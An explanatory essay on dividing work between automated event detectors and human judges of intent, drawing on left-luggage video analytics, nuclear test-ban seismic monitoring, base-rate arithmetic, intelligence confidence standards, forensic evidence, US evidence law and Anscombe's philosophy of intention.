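# Separating Event Detection from Judgements of Motive in AI Surveillance and Decision Support

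## Events, intent and motive: what is being separated

Separating event detection from judgements of motive divides work between automated systems and people. Software establishes that something happened at a given place and time, and estimates how likely the report is to be correct. A person then decides why it happened and whether anyone meant harm. The idea applies to any automated system that monitors or checks human conduct, such as camera networks in stations, sensors along borders and seabed cables, and programs that compare income records for a benefits office. Such a system may reliably detect what happened but have very little evidence of why.

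### A suitcase on a platform

A camera on a railway platform shows a suitcase beside a bench. An observer might make five statements about it, each claiming more than the one before: an object is present; nobody has stood near it for 60 seconds; its owner has gone; the owner left it on purpose; the owner meant harm.

Anyone with the recording can check whether an object is present. They may mistake a shadow for a suitcase, but a better picture or a walk to the bench would correct the mistake. They can also check whether anybody has stood near the object for 60 seconds, once someone has defined "near". Researchers who test left-luggage software set a distance in metres and a time in seconds. Choosing these numbers is a matter of policy, and different numbers would define a different event, but once they are set, two people with a tape measure and a clock ought to agree on whether the event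 occurred.

It is hard to establish from video that the owner has gone, because no camera records ownership. A recording can show that a particular person carried the case in, put it down and walked out of view. The *i-LIDS User Guide* (British Home Office, 2011), the handbook to a library of test footage for video-analysis software, defines an "abandoned object" by visible facts of this kind. A person sets down an object that they had with them when they entered the clip, leaves the detection area without it, and has not come back to it after more than sixty seconds, while the object remains in the area. The definition treats the person who carried the object in as its owner, and counts them as gone once they are outside a marked part of the picture, though they may be at a ticket machine ten metres away. It can also be unclear who carried the object in. Detection programs have often chosen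 the tracked person nearest to the bag when it first appears as a stationary object, a rule that can easily fail on a crowded platform.

To establish that a person who is out of the camera's view has left the station, staff need other cameras, ticket records or a search. SUBITO, a research project funded by the European Commission, worked on this problem. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* lists the project's aims as quickly detecting abandoned baggage, quickly identifying the person who left it, and quickly determining that person's location or path. Even a system that met all these aims perfectly would not show why the person left the baggage.

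The recording is not enough to establish that the owner left the case on purpose. A traveller who forgets a case and one who means to leave it can both put it down, stand beside it for a while and board the train without it. The recording may show some evidence of intent, such as a glance back from the carriage door. Most of the useful evidence is found elsewhere, such as in a call to the lost property office from the next station, a message asking a friend to collect the case, or the traveller's answer when an officer asks.

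Someone who leaves a suitcase on a platform deliberately may not mean any harm. The wheels may have broken, or someone may be coming to fetch it. Opening the case would show whether it holds explosives, which staff urgently need to know when deciding whether to clear the platform. Even if it does, the carrier's intent would remain uncertain, since he might have carried the case for someone else without knowing what was in it. Finding no explosives would not settle his intent either, because in English law it is an offence to place any article anywhere with the intention of making someone believe that it is likely to explode and cause injury or damage. A hoaxer could commit this offence with a suitcase full of laundry, and the footage could look the same as that of a traveller who forgot his case.

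### Event, intent, motive and confidence

An *event* is something that happened at a particular place and time and can be described without saying what anyone wanted. *Intent* is what a person was trying to bring about by an action, and *motive* is why they wanted that result. For example, a thief and someone rescuing a child from the heat might break the window of a locked car in the same way. The event and the immediate intent are the same, but the motives differ. *Motive attribution* is assigning an intent or a motive to someone based on observed behaviour.

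Whether a goal counts as an intention or a motive depends on which other goal it is compared with. The legal scholar Guyora Binder (2002) points out in *The Rhetoric of Motive and Intent* that a long chain of goals may explain a single act, and that any goal in the chain is an intention relative to a more remote goal and a motive relative to a more immediate one. For example, a rescuer breaks the glass to reach a child, and reaches the child to save her life. Reaching the child is a motive relative to breaking the glass and an intention relative to saving her life. This distinction matters less for dividing work between machines and people than it does for lawyers, because naming any goal in the chain is a claim about what the rescuer wanted.

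*Detection confidence* is the probability a system assigns to its report that an event occurred. The report is usually an *alert*, a message telling a person that a defined event seems to have happened. A confidence of 0.95 on an abandoned-object alert means that somebody probably set the object down, left, and stayed away, as the event's definition requires. It does not measure danger. If, to use invented figures, one in every million bags that meet the definition holds a bomb, the probability that the alert concerns an abandoned bag with a bomb in it is 0.95 × 1/1,000,000, a little under one in a million. Improving the camera until the confidence reached 1 would raise that probability only to one in a million.

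A label can imply intent even when its definition describes only an event. The Home Office guide names the alarm for a fenced strip of ground "Fence Attack" but defines it only as a person being present in the detection zone. The footage files record how the person moved, with values ranging from "Walk" through "Crawl" to "Walk with ladder", but a gardener walking through the zone would meet the definition as fully as an intruder with a ladder. Similarly, a swimmer in a marked stretch of water counts as a "Water attack", and the field that records whether the owner of abandoned baggage wore smart or casual clothes is called "SuspectDressCode". These labels are annotations for testing software, and perhaps nobody thought much about the wording. But if such a label appeared on an operator's screen, the operator would read it as an accusation, although the software had established only that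 someone was present.

### Where the division comes from

Lawyers separated the outward act (*actus reus*) from the guilty mind (*mens rea*) centuries before there were machines to detect either. Binder recounts a 1922 history by Albert Levitt that traced the phrase *mens rea* to Augustine's teaching on perjury. Augustine taught that a man who means to lie sins even if his words turn out to be accurate, while one who says something false while trying to tell the truth does not. A listener with a perfect transcript and full knowledge of the facts could still not tell which speaker had sinned.

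Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template statute that the American Law Institute drafted for US states, a conviction requires, with limited exceptions, purpose, knowledge, recklessness or negligence towards every material element of the crime. Which of these states of mind is required depends on the crime. A person acts purposely towards a result when causing it is his "conscious object". The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's draft *Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code* gives the example of a person who pulls a trigger with the goal of killing the victim, and treats any ulterior motive as additional to that desire. Canadian courts also distinguish intent from motive. In *Lewis v. The Queen* (1979), Justice Dickson described intent as the exercise of free will to use particular means to produce a particular result, and motive as "that which precedes and induces the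 exercise of the will".

A later Canadian case shows that even a judge can confuse motive with intent. René Hamilton e-mailed an advertisement to more than 300 people, offering a program that generated working credit card numbers, and made at least 20 sales. Prosecutors charged him with, among other things, counselling fraud. The trial judge acquitted him because "[h]is motivation was monetary". The Supreme Court of Canada, in *R. v. Hamilton* (2005), held that she had confused motive with intent and ordered a new trial on that count. A man can want money and also intend that his customers commit fraud, since their fraud is what makes the product worth buying. The courts had the full text of the advertisement, so there was little doubt about what Hamilton had sent, but they still disagreed about his state of mind. The court of appeal upheld the acquittal, and the Supreme Court divided six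 to three.

Criminal law separates the questions but usually leaves both to the same judge or jury, so it does not by itself support giving them to different deciders. The history of the maxim that motive is irrelevant to guilt offers a closer precedent. According to Binder, legal reformers from the late eighteenth century onwards associated intentions with behaviour, which a court could compare with a rule, and motives with character, which called for discretionary moral judgement. Courts at that time could still create crimes. By telling them to ignore motive, the reformers were urging them to apply fixed definitions and urging legislatures to write some. The distinction served to settle who would decide what, and Binder argues that the maxim served little purpose once legislatures had taken over defining offences.

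Military staffs similarly distinguish an opponent's capabilities from its intentions. Engineers who built systems for those staffs gave the idea a more technical form in data fusion, which combines data from several sources to estimate the state of something. In the late 1980s, the Data Fusion Subgroup of the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL) produced a model that sorts this work into levels. *Evolution of the JDL Model* (Steinberg, Bowman, White and colleagues, 2023) lists the original classes as objects, situations, threats and processes. A revision in the late 1990s added signals and features below these as level 0 and broadened "threats" to scenarios and impacts.

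On the platform, level 0 deals with patterns of light and dark, and level 1 with a suitcase and a man. Level 2 covers how they are related, in this case that the man carried the suitcase and has left it. Level 3 covers what may follow, including whether the suitcase threatens anyone. Level 4 covers the state of the system itself, such as whether a camera has drifted out of alignment. Alan Steinberg (2006), in *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment*, follows earlier work in treating a threat as a product of capability, opportunity and intent, so intent is one of several factors considered at level 3.

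Steinberg's account also explains why the lower levels are easier to automate. Estimates about single objects rest on strong physical models of, for example, how a vehicle moves or what a radar signature looks like, whereas estimates about situations and threats rest mostly on weak models of how people and groups behave. The shift away from physical models begins below the level of threat. Steinberg notes that most relations between things cannot be observed directly and must be inferred from what the things are like and what they do. His list of such relations includes ownership, which he classes as conventional, and believing and fearing, which he classes as cognitive. The statement "its owner has gone" therefore already contains an inference, before anyone asks about harm.

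The model does not assign the upper levels to people, either. Steinberg treats the division of tasks between humans and machines as an engineering problem. One variant from 2004–05 distinguished "explicit" fusion by machines from "tacit" fusion by humans. Steinberg and colleagues call that distinction a bit anthropocentric because they see no fundamental reason why machines could not do the higher-level work, or people the lower. They also say of the whole scheme, "We made it up." The levels help engineers sort problems by the methods that tend to solve them, but they do not determine whether a person or a machine should solve them.

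### The proposal and the questions it raises

Under the proposal, machines report events, each with its detection confidence, and people judge intent and motive. Part of its attraction is that people can check a disputed event report against the recording and the event's definition. They can't check a judgement of intent this way, so the proposal's supporters can argue that it should come from someone who can ask questions, listen to an explanation and answer for the result.

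France wrote a version of this into its 2023 law on algorithmic analysis of security-camera images at large events and on public transport. The Conseil constitutionnel, the country's constitutional court, upheld the provisions with one reservation. As the court described the law, the software may only draw attention to predetermined events that it was programmed to detect. Its output cannot by itself be the basis for any decision about an individual or any prosecution, and the software stays under its operators' control. But the events must be ones likely to present or reveal a risk of terrorism or of serious harm to people, so somebody has to judge that risk in advance, when drawing up the list.

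Parts of the security industry want systems to interpret events as well as detect them. Writing for the vendor Ambient.ai, Kevin Fuchs (2025) argues in *Shifting "Observe and Report" to "Interpret and Act"* that older sensors can detect motion but cannot determine whether it is a threat, which leaves security teams struggling with false alarms. On this view, a system that only detects events does not do the hard part, which is judging whether they are threats.

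The proposal's value depends on three questions. One is whether people can describe events without implying intent. "A person is in the zone" seems to do this, but "loitering" is harder. Researchers have defined it as staying in view for more than 60 seconds, which on a platform includes almost everyone waiting for a train, yet the word still suggests wrongdoing. If every useful event description does the same, the alert already contains a judgement of intent before any person sees it.

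It also matters whether people judge intent better than machines do. If people are slower and no more accurate, the argument for leaving decisions about motive to them would have to rest on responsibility or fairness.

The separation between detecting events and judging intent also has to hold in practice. An operator who receives forty alerts an hour may come to treat each one as a finding of guilt, or stop looking at them. An office may let a mismatch between two records trigger a penalty letter that no official has read. In either case, nobody would be judging intent, even though the written procedure would still assign that judgement to a person.

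## How an event can be established and reported with its confidence

To establish an event, someone has to define it, detect it, decide how strong a signal must be to report it, find out how often such reports are right, and check the result against other evidence. Each step can introduce errors, and a good report includes an estimate of how large they may be.

### Definition, detection and threshold

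A definition is testable if two people who apply it separately nearly always agree, as they would with the 60-second rule for the suitcase. It also has to settle borderline cases, such as an owner who comes back for five seconds and leaves again.

The network that monitors for nuclear explosions is a useful example of the remaining steps, because seismologists have published its methods in detail. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs the network, and its International Data Centre analyses the recordings. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at Middlebury College, points out in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) that the treaty "does not define what an explosion is", so China and Russia may read it as permitting small nuclear chain reactions. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*,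 the negotiating states all understood the ban to cover any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. The data centre does not need to settle this question, because it looks only for a source of waves whose place, time and size would together account for the signals at several stations.

*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes the standard seismic detector. Software averages the strength of the ground's motion over a short window and a long one, then divides the first average by the second. In steady noise the ratio stays near one. When a wave arrives, the short average jumps while the long one barely moves, and the software records a detection once the ratio passes a threshold. The detector is robust because it works for waves of any shape, but for the same reason a passing lorry can set it off.

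A lower threshold catches weaker signals but lets in more noise. No setting is correct for every purpose, so someone has to weigh missed events against false alarms or decide how many detections the next stage can handle. Kitov did the latter when he reprocessed three days of the network's data with a more sensitive method, which compares new signals with recordings of past events. He set each station's threshold to allow one detection a minute, or 1,440 a day. Most of these would not have led to an accepted event, but the next step removes them easily, because the software accepts an event only if the arrival times at several stations fit a common source to within two seconds.

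People help detect events as well as interpret them. Kitov reports that about 60% of the events in the data centre's final bulletin start from the automatic list, and that analysts find the rest in other ways, including searches from scratch. Even so, the bulletin misses many small events. For the region around Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, he estimates that it is complete only above about magnitude 4.0. A bulletin with no entry for a given day is therefore weak evidence that no smaller event occurred. A report that no event occurred should state the size below which the system would probably have missed one.

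### Calibration and a second sensor

A detector outputs a raw score, and a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that the event occurred in 90% of such cases. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events actually occur. To measure it, staff collect many past outputs, including some below the alert threshold, group them by score, and check by independent means how many in each group were real. If 200 outputs scored about 0.9 and only 120 were real, the system is overconfident at that level and should report 0.6. Engineers usually correct this with a curve that converts raw scores into observed frequencies, fitted to cases that were not used to build the detector.

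Checking how reliably a system detects events requires cases in which somebody knows the truth. Staff can walk to the bench to check a report of a suitcase on a platform, and scientists can set off an underground explosion themselves. On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration detonated chemical high explosives underground. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026) reports that the Energy Department said the aim was to get better at detecting low-yield nuclear explosions. Such experiments can give seismologists recordings whose cause they already know.

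Besides being well calibrated, a useful detector has to give real events higher scores than other cases. If an event occurs in one case in 10,000, a program that gave every case a probability of 0.0001 would be perfectly calibrated but would never help anyone find an event.

A second sensor helps most when it is unlikely to repeat the first one's mistakes. Two cameras above the same platform may both mistake a shadow for a suitcase, but a person who walks over to look will not. The test-ban network therefore samples the air for radioactive gas as well as recording vibrations. An earthquake can look like an explosion on a seismograph, but it does not produce the fresh mixture of gases that a nuclear chain reaction does. Coxhead and Jepsen (2009) write in *Putting the CTBT into practice* that North Korea's 2006 test showed the particular value of gas detection. Finding the gas is stronger evidence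 for a nuclear explosion than finding none is against one, because a well-sealed explosion may release no detectable gas.

### What to put in the report

For the suitcase on the platform, a good alert might contain the following.

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Observation | A person set down a case, walked out of the marked area and did not return within 60 seconds |
| Time and place | Platform 2, third bench, 14:06:10 to 14:07:24 on 3 May |
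| Confidence | 0.9 that these facts meet the definition of an unattended object |
| Known causes of error | In crowds, this camera sometimes loses track of an owner who comes back |
| Innocent explanations not excluded | The owner may be at the ticket machine, which is out of view, or may have asked someone to watch the case |
| Raw data | Link to the recording from 14:04 to 14:09 |

The example uses "unattended" because "abandoned" suggests that the owner meant to leave the case for good. It also leaves out words such as "suspicious" and "hostile", which describe nothing that was observed. If the software displays such a word and an operator merely repeats it, her supervisor may mistake this for independent confirmation.

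The list of innocent explanations is harder to get right than the rest of the report. It can only include explanations somebody has thought of, and an operator with a long queue of alerts will soon stop reading a standard list. It probably works best when it is short and specific to the place, as with the ticket machine here.

### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Suppose a detector flags 95% of real events and wrongly flags 1% of other cases, and the event occurs once in 10,000 cases. The last figure is the *base rate*, or how common the event is before anyone considers the evidence about a particular case.

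In a million cases there will be 100 real events, and the detector will report 95 of them. It will also report an event in 1% of the other 999,900 cases, producing 9,999 false alerts. The operator will receive 10,094 alerts, of which 95 are correct, so any one alert has a 0.94% chance of being correct, or about one in 106.

Catching every real event would barely help, since only 100 of 10,099 alerts would be correct. The misfire rate matters far more because there are far more chances to misfire than to catch a real event. It would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,500 for half of the alerts to be correct.

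The same arithmetic explains why calibration can fail when a system moves to a new place. Suppose engineers test this detector on clips, half of which contain the event. About 99% of its alerts will be correct, so they might reasonably have it report a confidence of 0.99. On a platform where the event occurs once in 10,000 cases, the correct confidence for the same alert is less than 0.01, even though the detector's error rates are the same as in the test.

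There is a shorter way to do the calculation, which also separates the strength of the evidence from the base rate. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. An alert has a probability of 0.95 if the event occurred and 0.01 if it did not, so its likelihood ratio is 95. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it:

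odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Here the odds start at 1 to 9,999 and become 95 to 9,999, which is again a probability of 0.94%. If a second detector of the same quality also reports the event, and its mistakes are independent of the first's, the odds become 9,025 to 9,999, a probability of about 47%. If the second detector always makes the same mistakes as the first, its alert leaves the probability at 0.94%.

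Even an event that certainly occurred may be weak evidence of intent, as with the abandoned bags. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence. Suppose that a million people pass a rail yard in a year and ten of them intend sabotage. Nine of the ten cross a painted line around the yard, but so do 30% of everyone else (299,997 people), because the yard lies on a short cut to the car park. The likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 30%, or three. Even if the detector cannot be wrong about the crossing, the probability that a person who crosses intends sabotage is only 9 in 300,006, or about one in 33,000, compared with one in 100,000 before the crossing.

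An alert for a crossing that never happened is a *technical false positive*. An alert for one of the 299,997 innocent crossings is an *operational false positive*, because the event occurred as defined but was of no concern. Better sensors can remove only the technical kind. To reduce the operational kind, the yard's managers have to choose a different event, such as cutting through the fence at night. If five of the ten saboteurs do this, and only five other people in the million do, perhaps contractors who have lost a key, then a person who cuts the fence has an even chance of being a saboteur.

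Some events are therefore strong evidence of intent. But the conclusion about the fence depends on how many saboteurs there are and how they behave, and a rail yard that has never caught one doesn't have those figures. The yard can count how often its detector misfires by sending someone to look, but it usually can't count intentions that way.

### Likelihood and analytic confidence

US intelligence agencies have a rule, Intelligence Community Directive 203, for keeping a probability separate from the quality of the evidence behind it. A National Intelligence University research note lists the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, the flawed analysis that preceded the Iraq War, among those that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required reviews of whether intelligence reports properly expressed uncertainty. The Office of the Director of National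 Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, issued the directive in 2007. It approved revised versions in January 2015 and June 2023, according to its *IC Analytic Standards*.

Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysts should explain two kinds of uncertainty. *Likelihood* is how probable an event or development is. Analysts who express it in words must use a fixed scale, on which "unlikely" means 20–45%, "likely" means 55–80% and "almost certain" means 95–99%. *Confidence* concerns the basis for the judgement, including the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and how well the analysts understand the topic. To avoid confusion, analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

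Someone who has examined a coin and found it fair can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. An analyst with one old report about a minister may also put the chance that the minister will resign at 50%, but with low confidence, and a single new report could change that estimate a lot. A reader who sees only "50%" cannot tell these cases apart.

Engineers use "detection confidence" for what the directive calls likelihood, so the two meanings of "confidence" are easy to confuse. In the examples above, an operator could say with high analytic confidence that an alert has a 0.94% chance of being correct, if the error rates were based on years of checks. The one-in-33,000 figure for sabotage warrants low analytic confidence because the number of saboteurs was a guess. Both figures fall below the directive's scale, whose lowest term, "almost no chance", covers 1–5%, so a number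 works better than a phrase for rare events.

Under the directive, analysts must also distinguish the underlying information from their assumptions and judgements, and assess plausible alternative explanations. The first duty corresponds closely to the observation in the suitcase alert, and the second to its innocent explanations. The directive still allows judgements in reports, and cautions analysts against avoiding difficult ones just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

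### The test-ban treaty's data centre

The nuclear test-ban treaty goes further and gives observation and judgement to different institutions. Since 1996, 187 states have signed it, but it has not entered into force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not. The CTBTO already operates 307 of the 337 facilities planned for its network.

Paragraph 18 of Part I of the treaty's Protocol, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, requires the data centre to publish lists of all detected signals and of the events it has located, with the calculated values and their uncertainties. The centre must also publish a screened bulletin, which filters out events that look like natural phenomena or non-nuclear human activity such as mine blasts. For each event, it must give a number showing how far the event meets the screening criteria.

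Coxhead and Jepsen explain that the screening criteria are cautious, to give high confidence that no nuclear explosion is filtered out. An event that remains after screening has therefore not been ruled out as a nuclear explosion, which is a much weaker finding than identifying it as one. The network reports around 100 events a day for possible further investigation.

The centre supplies all this "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event", which remain the responsibility of the member states. The treaty therefore leaves states to judge the physical cause of an event as well as any motive behind it. They decide whether the ground shook because of an earthquake, a mine blast or a nuclear device, even though that question has a correct answer. Under the same rule, software on a railway platform would report a stationary object of a certain size and leave people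 to decide whether it was a suitcase.

Coxhead and Jepsen explain that under nuclear safeguards and the chemical weapons ban, the international agency assesses the technical evidence and reports to states on compliance. The test-ban arrangement leaves that assessment to each state, and they see both a problem and an opportunity in this. A state needs its own experts, or partners who have them, but it can decide how to organise the work. Coxhead and Jepsen also expect that when several stations in different countries record an event, nobody should dispute that it happened, even if they disagree about the explanation.

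Under the Protocol, the data centre can help a state interpret an event, but the result counts as that state's product. The state can ask the centre's experts to help identify the event's source, or have the centre apply screening criteria that the state wrote.

A dispute in 2026 tested the arrangement. On 6 February, Thomas DiNanno, a US undersecretary of state, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The same day, CTBTO (2026) stated that its network had not detected "any event consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" at the time of the alleged test. The statement combined detection with interpretation, so a reader could not tell whether the stations had recorded nothing or had recorded something that did not look like a test. Five days later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reported that its ambassador in Vienna had cited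 the statement when rejecting the accusation.

A second statement from CTBTO (2026), on 17 February, was much closer to a good event report. The network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 UTC. The statement gave coordinates for each and explained that the network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far below that, so their cause could not be assessed with confidence "with this data alone". The statement's main omission was a margin of error for the coordinates. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, found a small signal from the same region and, Liang reports, warned that the location "cannot be tightly constrained".

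States and experts then drew different conclusions from much the same data. Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Ben Dando of NORSAR agreed that the ratios of different seismic waves were consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, and he thought a natural event was still possible. In the terms of Directive 203, Yeaw stated a likelihood, and Dando mainly questioned how much confidence to place in it.

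Other evidence did not settle the matter. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found the satellite images inconclusive. Kitov's more sensitive method produced 30 candidate events in the wider region over three days, 12 of them on 22 June, where the official bulletin had only one. Analysts had not reviewed the candidates, but most fell within working hours, which suggested they came from mining and other industry. Small events with ordinary causes seem to be common there, so a small event alone does not indicate a test.

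The one event in the official bulletin also shows why the Protocol requires uncertainties. Kitov gives it a magnitude of 3.87 and a depth of zero. CSIS, citing the US Geological Survey, lists an event at the same minute, apparently the same one, as magnitude 4.1 and ten kilometres deep. The difference in depth between these two competent catalogues matters because a shallow depth can be a reason to suspect an explosion.

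Writers can easily slip from reporting an event to interpreting it without noticing. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis by the German foreign policy institute SWP, describes the signals as two "clearly distinguishable explosions", although the CTBTO had reported only two seismic events. A few paragraphs later it suggests that the second signal came from a collapsing cavern, which would not be an explosion. SWP also argues that if the blast took place in a cavern that muffled it, its true yield was 200 to 400 tonnes rather than 10, and that a yield that large strongly suggests a nuclear device. The larger figure assumes a muffled explosion, so it does little to show that one occurred. SWP does call the evidence inconclusive, and it discusses China's possible motives in a separate section, but the mistake comes earlier, in its description of the event.

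### Forensic propositions and the likelihood ratio

Forensic scientists also sort claims by how far they go beyond the physical evidence. If police find glass fragments on a man's jacket after someone has broken a car window, the *source* proposition is that the fragments came from that window, the *activity* proposition is that the man broke it, and the *offence* proposition is that he committed a crime, such as attempted theft. Scientists routinely address the source, and they can address the activity if they know enough about how glass travels and how long it stays on clothing. The court decides whether he committed an offence, because that depends on his intent and on questions of law.

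At each level the scientist compares two propositions, usually the prosecution's and the defence's, and reports how much more probable the findings are under one than the other. Suppose the fragments match the window and, to use an invented figure, one in 50 other pieces of glass would match equally well. The findings are then 50 times more probable if the fragments came from the window than if they came from other glass, so the likelihood ratio at source level is 50.

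At activity level, the likelihood ratio can change sharply with the alternative explanation. Suppose there is a 40% chance of finding this many matching fragments on someone who broke the window an hour earlier, and a 2% chance of finding them on someone who was never near it. The likelihood ratio is 20. If the man says instead that he was standing beside the person who broke the window, flying glass could easily have reached him. With a 30% chance of finding such fragments on a bystander, the ratio falls to about 1.3, and the glass hardly helps distinguish between the two explanations. The jacket and the laboratory results are the same in both comparisons, so a reported ratio is incomplete unless the scientist also names the alternative.

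The glass fragments are not evidence of motive. A thief and a rescuer who break the window in the same way would collect the same fragments, so the likelihood ratio between theft and rescue is 1, and more sensitive laboratory equipment would not change it. To separate the two explanations, a court needs evidence that is more probable under one than the other, such as a child in the back seat or a call to the emergency services.

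A scientist who reports only the likelihood ratio also leaves the other evidence to the court, which has heard it. A ratio of 50 multiplies the odds that the fragments came from the window by 50. It does not by itself make the window 50 times more likely than any other source, because the odds before the glass evidence depend on everything else in the case. If those odds were 1 to 1,000, they become 50 to 1,000, a probability of a little under 5%. The prosecutor's fallacy is to treat the probability of the evidence if the defendant is innocent as the probability that he is innocent given the evidence.

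This ranking would put most surveillance alerts at activity level or below. "A person climbed the fence" describes an activity, while "a trespasser entered" implies an offence, even though the person may have had permission. Software that computes the probability of a goal from a sequence of actions is meant to work at a higher level of the ranking, and it needs figures for how people with different goals behave.

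### Rule 704(b) and *Diaz v. United States*

US federal law sets a similar limit on expert witnesses. Federal Rule of Evidence 704(b) bars an expert witness in a criminal trial from stating an opinion about whether the defendant had the mental state that the crime or a defence requires. The rule leaves those matters to "the trier of fact alone", usually the jury. It does not apply to civil cases or to witnesses who are not experts. Congress added the rule after experts for the two sides gave opposing opinions on John Hinckley's sanity at his trial for shooting President Reagan in 1981.

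The U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed in *Diaz v. United States* (2024) about how far the rule reaches. Delilah Diaz drove up to a border crossing from Mexico in August 2020. An officer who tried to roll down a rear window felt resistance and heard a crunch in the door. A handheld device measured an abnormal density there, and officers brought in a drug-detection dog and an X-ray machine. They found 56 packages holding more than 54 pounds of methamphetamine. After these independent checks, nobody disputed that she had carried drugs across the border. The charge also required that she had done so knowingly, and Diaz said the car was her boyfriend's and she had no idea what was in it.

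The prosecution called Andrew Flood, a Homeland Security agent, as an expert on drug trafficking. The trial judge barred him from testifying that all couriers know what they are carrying, but let him testify that most do. Flood told the jury that "in most circumstances" the driver knows, because traffickers are reluctant to risk a valuable load on someone who might take it anywhere. He accepted that traffickers sometimes use couriers who do not know. The jury convicted Diaz, and she was sentenced to 84 months.

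In *Diaz v. United States*, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. Justice Thomas, for the majority, reasoned that a statement about all couriers includes the defendant and is therefore an opinion about her, whereas a statement about most couriers leaves the jury to decide whether she is an exception. Justice Jackson's concurrence stressed that the defence can use such evidence too, noting that Diaz had called a car specialist who testified that a driver would almost certainly not have known about the drugs. Experts can also describe the typical mental states of people with schizophrenia or of victims of domestic abuse, whom jurors might otherwise misjudge.

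Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, thought the distinction between "most" and "all" defeated the rule's purpose. Everyone agreed that Flood could not have testified that Diaz "most likely knew". Gorsuch could not see why the same probability became acceptable once Flood applied it to a group that included Diaz, and he asked whether an expert might next say that 99% of couriers know. He also argued that if Flood's opinion was not about Diaz's state of mind, as the government claimed, it was hard to see how it was relevant to her trial.

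The majority has a reasonable answer to the point about relevance, since evidence can change the probability of a conclusion without stating it. Flood gave the jury a base rate, which jurors could combine with what they knew about Diaz, such as her admission that she did not know her boyfriend's phone number or address. If Flood had said that Diaz herself most likely knew, he would have done that step for them. Gorsuch's objection is stronger as a prediction about how people behave. A juror who hears that 99% of couriers know may not consider much other evidence. An operator may do the same when a screen shows that most people who trigger a certain alert are thieves, even though the message names nobody.

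Gorsuch's doubts about where the base rate came from are harder to answer. Government experts used to testify that all couriers know they are carrying drugs, but prosecutors changed the claim to "most" after courts saw too much evidence of couriers who did not. He also suspected that the reasoning was circular. An expert's testimony helps to convict a courier, and the conviction then becomes part of the experience that the next expert relies on. A detector that learned from its own alerts would have the same problem. The legal blog Dorf on Law (2024) accepts that reliability is a valid concern but argues that it belongs under Rule 702, which governs the quality of expert evidence. It also suggests that jurors may sometimes need expert help when the circumstances are unfamiliar to them. Gorsuch hoped that judges would use Rule 702 and the rules on relevance and unfair prejudice to keep such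 testimony out.

Between her conviction and her sentencing, Diaz confessed that she had invented the boyfriend, had smuggled drugs before and had volunteered for the trip. Her confession confirmed the jury's judgement of her, but it could not show whether Flood was right about most couriers, because those who did not know they were carrying drugs would have nothing to confess.

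## Philosophical arguments about reading intent from behaviour

The jurors who convicted Delilah Diaz had to infer what she knew from her words and actions. People make such judgements every day, and most philosophers accept that these judgements are often right. Philosophers disagree about what makes them right and how much an observer has to know besides the behaviour itself.

### One movement under many descriptions

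Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an action is intentional if it makes sense to ask the person why they are doing it, where the question calls for a reason for acting and not just a cause. A man who knocks a cup off a table because a face at the window made him jump can name a cause, but he was not trying to achieve anything. Someone who explains a killing by saying "He killed my father" gives a reason.

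Anscombe's question "Why are you doing that?" does not apply if the person can truthfully answer "I was not aware I was doing that". Her example is a man sawing a plank, who may not know that the plank is oak or that it belongs to Smith. Sawing a plank, sawing oak and sawing Smith's plank are all the same act, but he does it intentionally only under the descriptions he knows about. Camera footage and a timber yard's records could prove that he sawed Smith's plank without showing that he knew whose it was.

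In her best-known example, a man pumps water into the cistern that supplies a house with drinking water. Someone has poisoned the source. The people in the house are party chiefs who are exterminating the Jews and may be planning a world war, and the poisoner hopes that better men will replace them. The poisoner has told the man all this. As the man pumps, he also contracts certain muscles, makes the pump click in a noticeable rhythm, and casts a shadow on a rockery, where it looks like a face from one position.

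All of these are true descriptions of what the man is doing. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe’s Intention*, a teaching essay, applies her test to several of them. If someone asks the man why he is poisoning the Nazis, he can answer that he wants to bring good men into power, but if they ask why he is tapping out a rhythm, he can only say that he didn't realise he was. He is therefore poisoning them intentionally and tapping out the rhythm unintentionally. A microphone would pick up the rhythm but not the poisoning.

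The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains that repeatedly asking "Why?" puts the intentional descriptions in order. The man moves his arm because he is pumping, and he pumps because he is replenishing the water supply. In the poisoning case, he replenishes the supply in order to kill the people who drink from it. Someone watching him at the pump could work out most of this sequence. But the last step depends on what is in the water and on what the man knows and wants, and his arm would move the same way regardless.

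Anscombe then changes the example so that the man still knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. On her account he is no longer poisoning the household intentionally, because he has given no reason for poisoning anyone. His movements, his knowledge and the deaths are the same as before. A court might not need to decide whether he poisoned them intentionally, since under the Model Penal Code a person who knows that his act is practically certain to kill can be guilty of murder without wanting anyone to die.

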